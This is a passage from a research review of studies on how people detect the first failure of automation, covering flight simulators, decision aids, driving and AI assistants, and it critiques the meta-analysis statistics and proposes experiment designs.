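The papers give different chi-square values for outside events. Hooey and colleagues gave 39.86 for first against later outside events (50% and 23%), and 24.70 for all first events against all later ones (48% and 29%). In their journal paper, Wickens and colleagues gave 24.7 for the outside events.

The raw counts show that Hooey and colleagues were right and that the journal paper put the overall value next to the wrong pair of percentages. The formula gives 24.70 for 94 of 195 against 181 of 625, and 39.86, within rounding, for 80 of 161 against 92 of 406. The error doesn't change the conclusion, because both values are far above any usual threshold before a correction for correlated answers.

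Other discrepancies are more serious. In the third paper, Wickens and colleagues gave a chi-square of 40.79 for outside events, which is close to the correct value. But they reported that pilots missed 55% of outside events and 19% of cockpit events. The other two papers and the full report show the opposite pattern, with pilots missing 29% of outside events and 39% of cockpit events.

The full report also includes a rule for programmers simulating pilots, which says the chance of missing a truly surprising event is 0.12 lower than the chance of missing an expected one. The report's tables show that it is 0.19 higher. Anyone reusing these results should start from the raw counts.

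### Most of the events were not failures of automation

The pooled events included aircraft on the runway, radio towers near the flight path, warning lights and severe weather alerts. In most of them, no automated system had failed. The exceptions, such as experiments by Beringer and Harris on autopilot malfunctions and one by Mosier and colleagues on automation bias, were a small part of the collection. When Gore and colleagues set up the attention model, they assumed that most of their data came from light aircraft without an airliner's automated flight management systems.

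A pilot who misses an aircraft on the runway has usually not been relying on a tool to detect it. Pilots may do better after the first event just because they have learned that this simulator contains hazards, so they look out of the window more. This expectancy effect could occur in a cockpit with no automation. When an automated tool fails for the first time, the effect could be larger, because people who trusted the tool may have stopped checking for themselves, or smaller, if they had heard in training that the tool makes mistakes. The 19-point difference doesn't measure either case, so it is only a rough guide for planning experiments on automation.

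Some events did resemble wrong advice. In four studies, pilots received faulty instructions from air traffic control, such as a clearance to turn onto an occupied taxiway. They missed 69% of the errors sent only as digital messages. But these instructions represented a controller's mistake, not a machine's, and the analysis did not separate the first error from later ones.

Only one of the team's comparisons was specifically about automation failing. In two studies, pilots whose aid failed to detect an event took 7.65 seconds on average to respond, while pilots without an aid took 5.05 seconds to respond to the same events. Gore and colleagues described this as a classic complacency effect, but with only two studies the p-value was 0.71. The studies also compared pilots with and without automation, so they can't show whether pilots respond worse to a first failure than to a later one. Gore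 and colleagues added that many other experiments on complacency existed but had not met their selection criteria.

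## What do other meta-analyses of imperfect automation show?

Most of the events in the pooled flight simulator studies were not automation failures. Other meta-analyses combine experiments in which automation did fail. They are mainly about how reliable automation has to be, how much of a task it should do, and how often people check it, and their main comparisons do not separate a participant's first failure from later ones.

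### How reliable does automation have to be?

Automation that makes mistakes can still be better than none. In 2007, Wickens and Dixon combined 35 comparisons from 16 studies to find the reliability at which people do equally well with and without an aid. *Separation Management* (Rein, Masalonis and colleagues, 2012) describes their scoring method. A comparison scored +1 if people did significantly better with the aid, −1 if significantly worse, and 0 if the difference was not significant. A few conditions that were significantly better or worse than another scored condition got +2 or −2. A straight line fitted to the scores crossed zero at a reliability of 70%, with a 95% interval from 63% to 77%. Below that point, an aid seemed more likely to harm performance than improve it.

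This is weak evidence about unexpected first failures because Wickens and Dixon accepted only studies whose participants had experienced the automation's errors in training, or at least knew from the instructions that it was imperfect. That makes sense for estimating the value of an aid people understand, but it leaves out the people most likely to be surprised.

The meta-analysis includes some first failures, since people who have only been warned that the automation can fail may still encounter their first failure during the study. It also includes Molloy and Parasuraman's 1996 experiment on a single failure. But most participants encountered many errors, and averaging over them hides most of any effect of the first. Suppose an aid makes 20 errors in a session, and people miss the first 50% of the time and each later one 25% of the time. The average miss rate is 26.25%, compared with 25%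 if being first made no difference.

Reliable runs also tend to be short at the relevant reliability levels. If an aid is right 70% of the time and errs at random, people see an average of 2.3 correct outputs before the first error. Even at 95%, the average is 19, about the same as the longer run in the spacecraft experiment.

Rein and colleagues redid the analysis for the US Federal Aviation Administration, which was considering whether to show controllers more of the warnings from a tool that predicts aircraft conflicts up to 20 minutes ahead. They kept the same rules about participants' expectations but replaced the scores with Cohen's d, a measure of effect size:

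d = (mean performance with automation − mean performance without it) / standard deviation

The change matters because significance depends on sample size as well as effect size. In one of the studies, an aid for detecting aircraft conflicts had a large benefit (d = 1.06) that was not significant. In another, an aid for a simple detection task had a smaller benefit (d = 0.43) that was significant. The old method would score the larger effect as 0 and the smaller one as +1.

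With 34 comparisons from 12 studies, the fitted line was:

d = 7.11 × reliability − 4.64

The fitted line crosses zero at 4.64/7.11, or about 65%. To estimate the uncertainty, Rein and colleagues drew 34 comparisons at random from their data, allowing repeats, and fitted a new line. They did this a million times, and the middle 95% of the crossing points ran from 39% to 72%. The lower end is an extrapolation, because no aid in the data was less than 60% reliable. The uncertainty is probably greater than this range suggests, because the method treats several comparisons from one study as independent.

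Reliability alone also predicts performance poorly. Among aids that were right 60–67% of the time, effects ranged from −2.37, a very large harm, to +3.23, a very large benefit. All nine negative effects came from two studies by the same research group using similar tasks. Rein and colleagues pointed out that without those two studies, there would be no crossing point between harmful and helpful automation to estimate.

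The kind of error may explain some of the variation. One of the two studies compared two aids that were each right 60% of the time, one that raised many false alarms and one that missed most of the events. The effects were −2.23 and −2.37 for the aid with false alarms, but −1.01 and +0.37 for the one with misses. The other study had a similar pair of aids, both 64% reliable, and they did about equal harm. So the evidence is mixed, but aids with the same overall reliability can differ in ways that matter in a study of failures.

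Reliability can also depend on how researchers count the times when a tool correctly stays silent. Suppose a tool examines 1,000 pairs of aircraft, of which 10 are in conflict. It detects 8 conflicts, misses 2, raises 12 false alarms and correctly stays silent about the other 978 pairs. It is right in 986 of 1,000 cases, or 98.6%. If correct silences don't count, it is right in 8 of 22, or 36%. Rein and colleagues found that the real tool's reliability was above their whole interval when they counted many correct silences and below it when they counted none.

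Anyone who measures a reliable run in correct outputs also has to decide whether to count correct silences. An alerting tool that has raised ten correct alarms may have been right ten times or several hundred, depending on that decision, and we don't know whether participants notice correct silences at all.

Rein and colleagues dropped the 1996 single-failure experiment because its manual condition differed too much from the automated one. Their version is statistically better than the original, but it contains even less evidence about first failures.

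### Does more automation make failures worse?

The main evidence for the lumberjack effect is a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments. In their reply to Jamieson and Skraaning, Wickens and colleagues summarised it as showing that with a higher degree of automation, people did better and had less work while the system functioned, but did worse when it failed and were less aware of what was going on.

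The result about failures comes from the nine experiments, out of 18, that measured return-to-manual performance, meaning how well people did a task themselves after the automation failed. The failure came after a period of reliable support, and none of the studies used failures in training to prepare people for it, so the data probably contain many first failures. But the team compared degrees of automation, not first failures with later ones. If people with more automation handle a first failure worse than people with less, that difference shows the effect of more automation and doesn't measure the effect of a failure being the first.

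Return-to-manual performance is also different from noticing a failure. A person may see at once that an aid has disappeared from the screen and still do the job badly. The team measured situation awareness by whether people missed a silent alarm or followed wrong advice, and by their answers to questions about the state of the system. Situation awareness had a weak average correlation with degree of automation (−0.29 across 11 studies), but readers can't separate the misses from the other measures.

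The published studies rarely reported effect sizes, so the team converted their results into ranks. In each study, the condition with the worst performance got rank 1, the next rank 2, and so on. Conditions that did not differ significantly shared a rank. The team also ranked the conditions by degree of automation, with manual work at the bottom, and calculated Kendall's tau, a correlation between rankings:

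τ = (pairs ranked in the same order − pairs ranked in opposite orders) / √(pairs that differ in automation × pairs that differ in performance)

Three degrees of automation give three pairs to compare. The table shows the possible results when performance after a failure either gets worse with more automation or does not change significantly.

| Result after the failure | Performance ranks, from least to most automation | τ |
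|---|---|---|
| Each step up is significantly worse | 3, 2, 1 | −1 |
| Only the highest degree is significantly worse | 2.5, 2.5, 1 | −0.82 |
| No significant differences | 2, 2, 2 | Recorded as 0 |

The average correlation over the nine studies was −0.34, with a one-sided p-value of 0.03, which counts only chance results in the predicted direction. The usual two-sided value would be 0.06, and the 95% interval for the average runs from −0.69 to +0.02. Five of the correlations were negative, between −0.33 and −1, two were zero, one was almost zero, and one was 0.33.

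That is moderate evidence that more automation made failures worse, but we can infer little from −0.34 about how much worse. The meta-analysis counts a non-significant difference as a tie, so a small study of a real effect will often count as a study with no effect. For example, Metzger and Parasuraman tested experienced air traffic controllers and found that they tended to do better by hand than with an aid that had become unreliable. The difference was not significant (p = 0.14), so the meta-analysis counts their study as zero.

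Suppose nine studies each compare two degrees of automation, with 12 people in each group, and the true miss rates are 48% with more automation and 29% with less. Each study has about a 17% chance of finding a significant difference, so most enter the meta-analysis as zeros and the average correlation is about −0.17. The average passes the team's one-sided test only if at least three of the nine studies are significant, which happens about 20% of the time. A researcher who instead pooled the miss counts from the same nine studies would have 108 people in each group and just over an 80% chance of detecting the effect.

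If each study instead had 102 people per group, the average correlation would be about −0.80. The effect on miss rates would be the same, so the average depends heavily on study size. The team acknowledged that their coding was coarse and might underestimate trends within a study. They had few usable effect sizes, and using ranks let them include studies they would otherwise have had to leave out.

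### The correlation of −0.90

The most striking result came from six studies comparing automation that only gathers or analyses information with automation that helps people choose or carry out actions. Across these studies, the team reported a correlation of −0.90 with return-to-manual performance and concluded that people become much more vulnerable to failures when automation takes over the choice of action.

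But only two of the six studies seem to have measured return-to-manual performance, both by Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch. Their correlations were −0.82 and −1, which average to −0.91, so the published −0.90 rests on these two studies, apart from rounding. The −0.90 also doesn't mean that the harm was nearly as large as possible, because a study with two conditions gets −1 for any significant difference, however small.

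These two studies also contribute much of the overall result. The other seven average −0.17, with a one-sided p-value of 0.14.

The team found the pattern while looking for anything that might explain differences between the studies. They also considered training, professional experience, the number of tasks and display design, none of which seemed to matter. The more explanations researchers try, the more likely one is to fit by chance, particularly with so few studies.

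More recent experiments differ on how the degree of automation affects people's responses when it fails. Griffiths and colleagues found slower responses when the more highly automated tool failed, but in the air traffic experiment with 192 people, misses were more common when the failed tool had done less of the task.

### Would professional operators show the same effect?

Students took part in 14 of the 18 experiments, and experts in only three. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, therefore tested the lumberjack effect in their nuclear control-room experiment, where licensed crews worked by hand or with one of three degrees of computer support. Situation awareness improved with more automation, the opposite of the lumberjack prediction. The expected effects on workload and performance after a failure did not appear.

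Wickens and colleagues doubted that this was a fair test. Besides their objection about the failed valve, they criticised the measure of situation awareness, in which operators judged which readings were important. An operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. They also noted that the study didn't measure routine performance, so it couldn't show a trade-off between routine performance and performance when automation fails. The crews also reported feeling more out of the loop with more automation, as the lumberjack effect predicts.

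Their doubts about statistical power were reasonable. When the same eight crews work under both conditions, a study has 80% power only if the average difference between conditions is at least about 1.2 times the standard deviation of that difference across crews. This is a very large effect, so the study could easily have missed a smaller one that mattered in a control room.

Jamieson and Skraaning are partly right to remain sceptical in *The Harder They Fall?*. Anyone who recommends a design principle for control rooms should be able to show that it holds there, and an average of mostly student experiments doesn't show this. Jamieson and Skraaning also suspected that any effect outside the laboratory was trivially small, but eight crews are too few to establish that.

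A researcher who later commented on the dispute warned against generalising from the few studies of experts and gave weight to the crews' reports. He recommended using Bayes factors, which can measure evidence for no effect as well as against it. A Bayes factor of 5 in favour of no effect, for example, means the data are five times as likely if there is no effect as if there is one. He described a factor above 3 as weak evidence and one above 10 as strong.

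A study of eight crews is too small for a Bayes factor to provide strong evidence of no effect. Even if the average difference between two conditions were exactly zero, the best possible result for the no-effect hypothesis, the Bayes factor would be just under 3 under a common default assumption about how large real effects tend to be. Reaching 10 would take more than 120 crews, even with a difference of exactly zero.

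The crews' experiment is therefore a reason to doubt that the lumberjack effect is always large among professionals, but it is not good evidence that the effect is absent.

### Do people check reliable automation less?

One explanation of the first-failure effect is that people stop checking automation that is consistently right. In the University of Michigan dissertation *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, Schuler (2024) collected evidence on this from 22 studies published between 1996 and 2021. Participants did at least two tasks at once, with an aid that either raised an alarm or stayed silent. Schuler distinguished participants who followed the aid blindly from those who checked it against other information.

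| | If alarms are 10 points more likely to be right | If silences are 10 points more likely to be right |
|---|---|---|
| People follow the aid without checking | 7 points more often | 9 points more often |
| People check the aid | 5 points less often | 9 points less often |

These slopes fit the idea that reliable automation makes people less watchful. However, the slope for checking alarms comes from only three publications, and the slope for checking silences from two. The results about blind following have more support, from 12 publications on alarms and nine on silences.

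Some studies recorded whether people agreed with the aid but not whether they had checked. Schuler kept these studies separate, because agreement can rise with reliability even if people never rely on the aid. Someone who can always see the right answer will agree 80% of the time with an aid that is 80% reliable, and 95% of the time with one that is 95% reliable. Researchers who want to measure reliance before a first failure therefore need to record checking directly.

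According to Schuler's fitted lines, blind following overtakes checking when alarms are right about 70% of the time and silences about 60%. Schuler noted that this is close to the 70% threshold from 2007 and suggested that people choose appropriately when to check. The similarity could easily be a coincidence, because few studies measured checking. The 2007 threshold is also about whether an aid improves performance, while Schuler's is about whether people check it more than half the time.

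Schuler described a more precise result from an experiment by Gérard and Manzey. When they reduced the share of correct alarms from 90% to 70%, people followed alarms blindly about 25% less. People followed silences blindly less by a similar amount when the share of correct silences fell only from 98% to 93%. People may therefore react strongly to a small number of missed alarms, which would be consistent with a large change after the first one. But the measure covers many trials, so it can't show whether the change came after one miss or built up over several.

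Schuler's meta-analysis has the same limitation, because it uses each study's average behaviour over the whole experiment. In Schuler's own experiments, people changed how they used an aid as they gained experience with it. Two groups could check equally often on average even if one checked steadily throughout and the other hardly checked until it met a failure. A first-failure researcher can't tell from the average how often people were checking just before the failure.

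### What could selective publication do?

Publication bias occurs when a study's results affect whether it gets published. In the earlier example of 1,000 small laboratories studying a real effect, 174 found a significant difference in the expected direction and 2 in the wrong one. If a reviewer codes these as −1 and +1 and the rest as 0, as in the lumberjack meta-analysis, the average is −0.17. But if journals publish all the significant results and only a quarter of the others, the average of the 382 published studies is −0.45.

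Selective publication can also make an effect appear when none exists. Suppose there is no true difference, and 25 of 1,000 laboratories get a significant result in the expected direction by chance. If journals publish all 25 of these studies but only one in ten of the others, the published average is −0.18. This is almost the same as the average for the real effect when every study is published, so a reviewer who sees only the average can't distinguish the two situations.

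A funnel plot, a common check for missing studies, shows each study's effect size against its precision. Small studies should scatter widely on both sides of the average. If those with weak or opposite results are missing, the plot is lopsided, but it can also be lopsided because small studies used different tasks or participants. A funnel plot needs effect sizes and their standard errors, so the lumberjack team could not have drawn one from ranks. Even with those data, nine studies would be too few to show much about whether results were missing.

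Rein and colleagues, Schuler, and the lumberjack team did not report any test for publication bias. Of the 12 studies Rein and colleagues used, nine had at least one significant result. That could reflect selective publication, but it could also mean that most of the aids made a real difference. Rein and colleagues also excluded some comparisons because the original papers gave too little detail to calculate an effect size. If authors describe non-significant results in less detail, these exclusions could bias the average even among published studies.

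Some of the researchers did look beyond journals. The lumberjack team asked colleagues for technical reports and included a study still in preparation. Schuler searched for theses and conference papers, and preferred a thesis to a journal article on the same data because theses usually reported more detail. These steps make it less likely that they missed non-significant results, but no search can find experiments that nobody wrote up. This may be especially common with first-failure experiments, because a laboratory that finds no difference with a dozen people per group has little to report.

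## Which designs would measure the effect better?

Most studies either are too small to isolate a first-failure effect or average the first failure with many later ones, so a good estimate will need new data. Researchers could test far more people, collect more data from each person, use a computer model to predict what they can't observe, or combine the work of many laboratories.

### One event each for thousands of people

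Psychologists who study inattentional blindness also get only one useful trial per person, because people start watching for surprises after the first one. Inattentional blindness means failing to notice a plainly visible object while concentrating on something else. In the best-known demonstration, about half of the viewers counting basketball passes miss a person in a gorilla suit.

Nartker, Firestone and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness*, dealt with this by running five online experiments with more than 25,000 people, each of whom had a single critical trial. In the first experiment, people judged which arm of a cross was longer, and on the fourth trial a red line also appeared. When asked whether they had noticed anything unusual, 28.6% said no. But when these people had to say which side the line had been on, 63.6% were right, compared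 with the 50% expected from guessing.

That result could mean that about a quarter of them knew the side and the rest guessed, or that all of them had a faint impression of the line. Either way, some people who reported seeing nothing had taken in some information about it. A first-failure experimenter could ask a similar question after a miss, such as which of two pairs of aircraft had been in conflict. If people who missed the conflict chose correctly more often than chance, some of them had probably registered it without acting.

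In three of the experiments, Nartker and colleagues also asked some people whether they had noticed anything when there had been nothing to notice. The share who said yes is the false-alarm rate. Together with the hit rate, the share who correctly reported a real object, it gives a measure of sensitivity:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the standard normal curve. In the last experiment, the hit rate was 71% and the false-alarm rate was 7.3%, so d′ was 0.55 + 1.45 = 2.0. Researchers normally calculate d′ from many trials by one person, but Nartker and colleagues pooled thousands of people who each did one trial and treated them as a single "super subject".

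Researchers need this measure to tell whether people who miss fewer later failures have become better at recognising them or just intervene more readily. This invented example takes its miss rates of 48% and 29% from the pooled flight studies.

| | Detected the failure | Intervened when nothing was wrong | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| First failure | 52% | 5% | 1.7 |
| Later failure, if people watch more closely | 71% | 5% | 2.2 |
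| Later failure, if people intervene more readily | 71% | 13% | 1.7 |

The miss rate falls by 19 percentage points in both cases, but only in the first are people better at spotting failures.

The method assumes that people need similar amounts of evidence before they say yes. If they differ widely, d′ will usually be too low. The method also describes only the group, so it can't show whether a particular person saw the object.

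Large samples are affordable online. Participants in one of the studies of AI assistants described below earned $16.50 an hour, or $2.75 for ten minutes. At that rate, the 820 people needed to detect a 19-point interaction would cost about $2,300, compared with about €57,000 at the €70 per person paid in the spacecraft experiment. However, a ten-minute session is too short for a two-hour reliable run, and someone who learned the task five minutes ago is a poor substitute for an air traffic controller. People at home may also miss a failure because a child or a smoke alarm interrupts them.

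### An AI assistant's first mistake

Experiments with AI assistants suit this approach because participants need little training. One of the four studies in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) came close to a first-failure experiment. In that study, 420 students answered 30 two-choice reasoning questions and then received advice on five of them. Some discussed each of the five with GPT-4.5, a language model from OpenAI, while others saw only a one-line hint. For the fifth, the researchers chose a question that the student had answered correctly and with great confidence, and the assistant always argued for the wrong answer.

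For half of the students, the assistant answered the first four questions correctly and made its first mistake on the fifth. For the others, it was wrong every time. Half of each group learned the correct answer after each question.

| | Followed the wrong advice when it was the first mistake | Followed it when it was the fifth mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, told the correct answers | 67% | 21% |
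| Conversation, not told | 38% | 48% |
| One-line hint, told the correct answers | 25% | 6% |
| One-line hint, not told | 19% | 16% |

The 46-point difference in the top row is large, with a 95% interval of roughly 29 to 63 points if the two groups were about equal in size. But it compares a perfect record with one of nothing but mistakes, so it doesn't show how much difference a single earlier mistake would make.

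Another of their experiments has a closer comparison, because it included an assistant that had been right on two of the first four questions. When the assistant then argued for a wrong answer, it persuaded 96% of students if this was its first mistake and 71% if it was its third. These percentages are consistent with 23 of 24 students and 15 of 21, a difference that gives p = 0.04 on Fisher's exact test. The students had been unsure of their original answers, so many might have switched anyway.

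Students who weren't told the correct answers showed no significant difference between a first mistake and a fifth, probably because they could hardly tell how reliable the assistant had been. Experimenters who measure a reliable run by the number of correct outputs therefore need to check that participants can tell the outputs were correct.

All of the runs had four questions, so the experiments can't show whether a longer run makes people easier to mislead. A short run may have some effect. In a later experiment with GPT-5, the assistant persuaded 74% of people who disagreed with it on the first question, before it had any record, and 90% after four correct answers. This is weak evidence about first failures, because Jones and colleagues had not planned the comparison and the assistant was arguing for the truth about half the time in both cases. Most people trusted the assistant from the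 start, which leaves little room for trust to grow during a run.

Other experiments with AI vary the number of mistakes. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 people ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram, with one, three or five errors. People then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a 50-cent reward if it succeeded. Average bids were 27, 24 and 21 cents. The experiment pointed out the results, so it measures how errors affect later reliance, not whether people notice them. Its direct record of expectancy is worth borrowing. Before each result, people predicted whether the tool would succeed and earned 10 cents if they were right. But someone who has to keep predicting success or failure will hardly be surprised by a failure.

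### Many failures and a model of each driver

The opposite approach is to test a few people many times. Mole and colleagues ran a steering experiment with 20 drivers, paying each £10 for an hour. After excluding one driver, they had about 3,600 trials of 15 seconds to analyse. To stop drivers from learning a few fixed responses, they mixed four recurring faults with 24 others that differed in severity and usually in timing. The fastest fault would have taken the car out of its lane in 2.2 seconds and the slowest in about 20.

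They analysed the results with a hierarchical model, which gives each driver their own typical response but assumes that all the drivers come from one population. Estimates for an unusual driver are therefore pulled towards the group average, more strongly when that driver's data are noisy. For a typical driver with no other task, the model gives:

seconds left at takeover = 0.33 + 0.36 × seconds available at the start of the fault

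If the car would leave its lane in 2 seconds, the average driver takes over in 0.95 seconds, with 1.05 seconds to spare. When drivers also had to listen for target letters, they had about 0.1 seconds less to spare and their response times varied about 10% more.

Because the model includes variation within and between drivers, researchers can use it to predict how often a new driver would take over too late. Mole and colleagues counted a takeover as too late if less than half a second remained. For a 2-second fault, the model predicts late takeovers in 1.3% of cases without the listening task and 4.4% with it.

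These predictions are for drivers who expect a fault. Every trial contained one, so each driver met 192, and only the first could have been a first failure. The researchers acknowledged this and cited an estimate from other studies that drivers take about a second longer when they have no experience of taking over. Adding that second, which this experiment couldn't measure, raised the predicted share of late takeovers above 75% for a car that stops turning on a typical rural or motorway bend.

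A modified version of the experiment could measure the effect by letting the steering work perfectly for half an hour, staging the first fault, and then running the other 191 trials to find out how quickly each driver normally responds to faults of that severity. In the model, response times to a fault that leaves 4.7 seconds have a trial-to-trial standard deviation of about 0.37 seconds. The standard error of the average over 19 drivers would be less than 0.1 seconds, so an extra second at the first fault would be obvious. Even if first responses varied three times as much, an extra second would be about four standard errors.

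The delay could still come from lack of practice. To check, the experimenter could warn a random half of the drivers just before the first fault, as Landman and colleagues did with their announced stall. If the warned drivers were nearly as slow as the others, surprise would not be the main cause. This design works best for failures that everyone eventually notices, because a driver who never responds gives only a lower bound on the response time.

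Repeated failures also let researchers compare kinds of failure. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an AI agent that produced correct work, obvious failures, or defects that were easy to overlook. When participants missed the hidden defects, they were often highly confident. But since each person worked through several conditions, the experiment can't show how much worse they were at catching the first defect.

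### Predicting misses from where people look

Some failures are too rare or dangerous to stage with enough people, and a computer model can predict responses to them cheaply. The team that pooled the flight simulator studies did so to test one called N-SEEV, which simulates a pilot's gaze moving around a cockpit. The letters stand for noticing, salience, effort, expectancy and value. The simulated gaze goes more often to places that are salient (easy to see), where changes are expected, and where missing something would be costly. It goes less often to places that take effort to reach because they are far from where the pilot is looking. In simplified form:

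pull of a location = salience − effort + expectancy + value

Each term also has a weight. The gaze fixates twice a second, and the model counts an event as missed if the gaze has not landed on it within 7.5 seconds (15 fixations).

In a simplified calculation, a small change in where pilots look has a large effect on the miss rate. If each of 15 fixations has the same independent chance p of landing on the event, the miss rate is (1 − p)¹⁵. The pooled miss rates for events outside the window were 50% for first events and 23% for later ones, which correspond to p = 4.5% and p = 9.3%. A pilot who directed about one more glance in 20 towards the right place would therefore account for the whole difference.

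Wickens and colleagues compared the model with six pooled miss rates, running it 1,000 times for each condition. They set expectancy to 0 for a first event and to 0.2 for a later one. The predicted and observed miss rates correlated at 0.73. All six predictions were within 14 percentage points of the data, and four were within 7.

The correlation is weak evidence because it is based on only six points. Its 95% interval runs from about −0.2 to 0.97, and the points are not fully independent because later events outside the window appear in two of the three comparisons. The choice of a 7.5-second limit also makes the test less independent. The team chose it to fit an earlier experiment, but they wrote that it also gave the best correlation with the pooled flight data.

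The size of the effect depends on the limit. In the simplified calculation, doubling the limit to 15 seconds lowers the miss rates from 50% and 23% to 25% and 5%, which shrinks the gap from 27 points to 20.

The model did worst on expectancy. It predicted a difference of about 10 points between first and later events, but the observed difference was 27. One of two explanations Wickens and colleagues offered was that more of the pilots meeting a first event had the distracting highway-in-the-sky display. Among pilots known to be flying without it, the difference was about 10 points, which gives this explanation some support.

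Their other explanation was that a first failure may differ from later ones in kind as well as degree. A pilot who has never considered an event might behave very differently from one who thinks it slightly possible, but in the model the step from 0 to 0.2 is like any other. The researchers pointed to prospect theory, which says that people making decisions under risk don't weigh very small probabilities in proportion to their size. The six miss rates aren't enough to distinguish this explanation from the effect of the display. An experimenter could test it by telling different groups that failures are impossible, very rare or occasional, and checking whether misses fall sharply between the first two groups.

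The team also used the model to predict responses to equipment that did not yet exist. It predicted that 52% of pilots who had to monitor a traffic display would miss a surprising event outside, and that 83% would miss it if they were also dealing with an engine failure. These figures are useful warnings for designers, but they aren't evidence of a first-failure effect because they depend on an expectancy value that the modellers chose.

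Few models of pilot error have been tested even this much. Wickens and colleagues' review, *Predicting Pilot Error in NextGen*, found 17 modelling efforts. Nine had some data to compare with, but none had a true quantitative validation. The reviewers said this was partly because errors are rare, which makes error rates unstable and differences between them hard to predict. Models are therefore most useful for deciding which experiments to run, for example by finding the display or workload at which a miss is most likely.

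### Pooling participants from many laboratories

Small experiments would be much more useful if several laboratories agreed in advance to run the same one. Each laboratory would randomly assign its participants to experience a first or a later failure, and would share a record for each participant. The analysis would let the baseline miss rate and the first-failure effect differ between laboratories, and would estimate the average effect and how much it varies.

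With L laboratories and n people in total in each condition, the variance of the average effect is:

variance = τ²/L + [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/n

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two miss rates, and τ is the standard deviation of the true effect between laboratories. Suppose the true effect averages 19 points and τ is 10 points. Ten laboratories with 12 people in each condition would estimate that average with a standard error of 6.9 points and have about 70% power. A single laboratory with 12 people in each condition would have 15% power.

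A single laboratory could test all 240 people, but it would learn less about the effect in general. Its result would depend partly on its particular task, instructions and participants, so its estimate of the average effect would have a standard error of nearly 12 points.

Individual records would also have made the pooled flight studies more informative. With a record for each pilot, an analyst could compare first and later events within a study and adjust for the display. But that comparison is possible only in studies that had both kinds of event, and few did, so each laboratory has to run both conditions.

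Individual records could also yield new results from old experiments. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with advice they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. These figures average over all 12 wrong suggestions. If the original files record the order, a researcher could separately analyze how each radiologist answered the first time a suggestion was wrong. This would give only 27 answers, but the researcher could combine them with answers from similar studies.

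Some recent experimenters already share such files. Mole and colleagues, Jones and colleagues, and Anthis and colleagues all published their data and analysis code.

Sharing a protocol can also give every laboratory the same error. If the instructions make people suspicious, all the laboratories will underestimate the effect, and their results will be consistent but wrong. Laboratories can reduce this risk by using two or three different tasks. They should also keep the details of the failure private until they have finished, since participants who read a published protocol could expect the failure.

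### A plan for one study

The following plan crosses run length, earlier failure and kind of failure in an online task. Participants learn to find and repair faults in a simulated plant, pass a test, and then work for about an hour, with one fault each minute. For part of the hour, they have an aid that raises an alarm and names the fault. They are told that it is reliable but can make mistakes. The critical failure always comes at minute 55, when the aid either names the wrong fault or stays silent.

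| Correct outputs just before the critical failure | Critical failure | No earlier failure | One earlier failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Wrong advice | 90 people | 90 people |
| 10 | Missing advice | 90 people | 90 people |
| 40 | Wrong advice | 90 people | 90 people |
| 40 | Missing advice | 90 people | 90 people |

Everyone works by hand until the experimenter switches on the aid. In the groups with an earlier failure, the aid gets its first fault wrong in the same way as it will at minute 55. In the other groups, the experimenter switches the aid on one minute later, so people handle that same fault by hand. The screen shows what was wrong after every fault, so anyone who misses the earlier failure finds out about it.

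The plan needs two kinds of control. A further 180 people work by hand for the whole hour and face the same critical fault, half with a plain alarm and half without one. Another 100 use the aid but stop just before minute 55 and estimate how likely the aid is to fail in the next ten minutes, which measures expectancy. This brings the total to 1,000 people.

The main outcome is whether the participant misses the failure, either by accepting the wrong diagnosis or by not reporting the unannounced fault within 60 seconds. The software also records response times, which readings people open, and how often, during the last ten correct outputs, they reject correct advice or report faults that don't exist. Researchers can use these false alarms to tell whether people who met an earlier failure are better at spotting the next one or just more inclined to object, without adding another group.

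The main analysis compares the 360 people with no earlier failure with the 360 who had one:

first-failure effect = average of [m(no earlier failure) − m(earlier failure)] over the four rows of the table

With 360 people on each side of a comparison, the study has 80% power to detect a difference such as that between 40% and 30%. It has the same power for the average effects of run length and kind of failure. The comparison with manual work is slightly less precise and could detect a difference of about 12 percentage points. The researchers should publish the analysis plan beforehand, report intervals in percentage points, and adjust for scores on the qualifying test.

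Interactions are much harder to detect. The table shows the smallest differences that studies of various sizes could detect with 80% power, counting only the eight main groups. Payments are based on 90 minutes at $16.50 an hour.

| People in the eight groups | Average effect of one factor | Interaction of two factors | Interaction of all three | Payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 360 | 14 points | 28 points | 56 points | $9,000 |
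| 720 | 10 points | 20 points | 40 points | $18,000 |
| 1,440 | 7 points | 14 points | 28 points | $36,000 |
| 2,880 | 5 points | 10 points | 20 points | $71,000 |

The version with 720 people is a reasonable compromise. It could show whether being first matters on average, and whether it matters far more for wrong advice than for missing advice, but not whether that difference depends on the length of the run.

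The researchers would have to recruit more than 1,000 people because some would be excluded. Jones and colleagues excluded about 13% of the students in their largest experiment, mostly for failing attention checks or answering too quickly. At that rate, this study would need about 1,150 recruits and cost about $28,000 in payments, plus the platform's fees and payments to people who fail the qualifying test. The exclusions should depend only on what people did before the aid arrived. Inattentive people are more likely to miss a failure, so excluding them for what they do after the groups' conditions diverge could bias the comparison.

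The result for run length will be the least certain of the three. The failure comes at the same minute for everyone, but people with the short run will have had 30 more minutes of manual practice by then. Forty minutes may also be too short for reliance to build up as it does over months of real use.

As in the spacecraft experiment, an earlier failure lowers the aid's success rate, and does so more in the short run (10 of 11 correct) than in the long one (40 of 41). This could make the earlier failure help people more after the short run, but the study could detect that difference only if it were at least about 20 points. The plan uses the same kind of failure both times, so it can't test whether a missed alarm prepares people for wrong advice. That would take four more groups, totaling 360 people.

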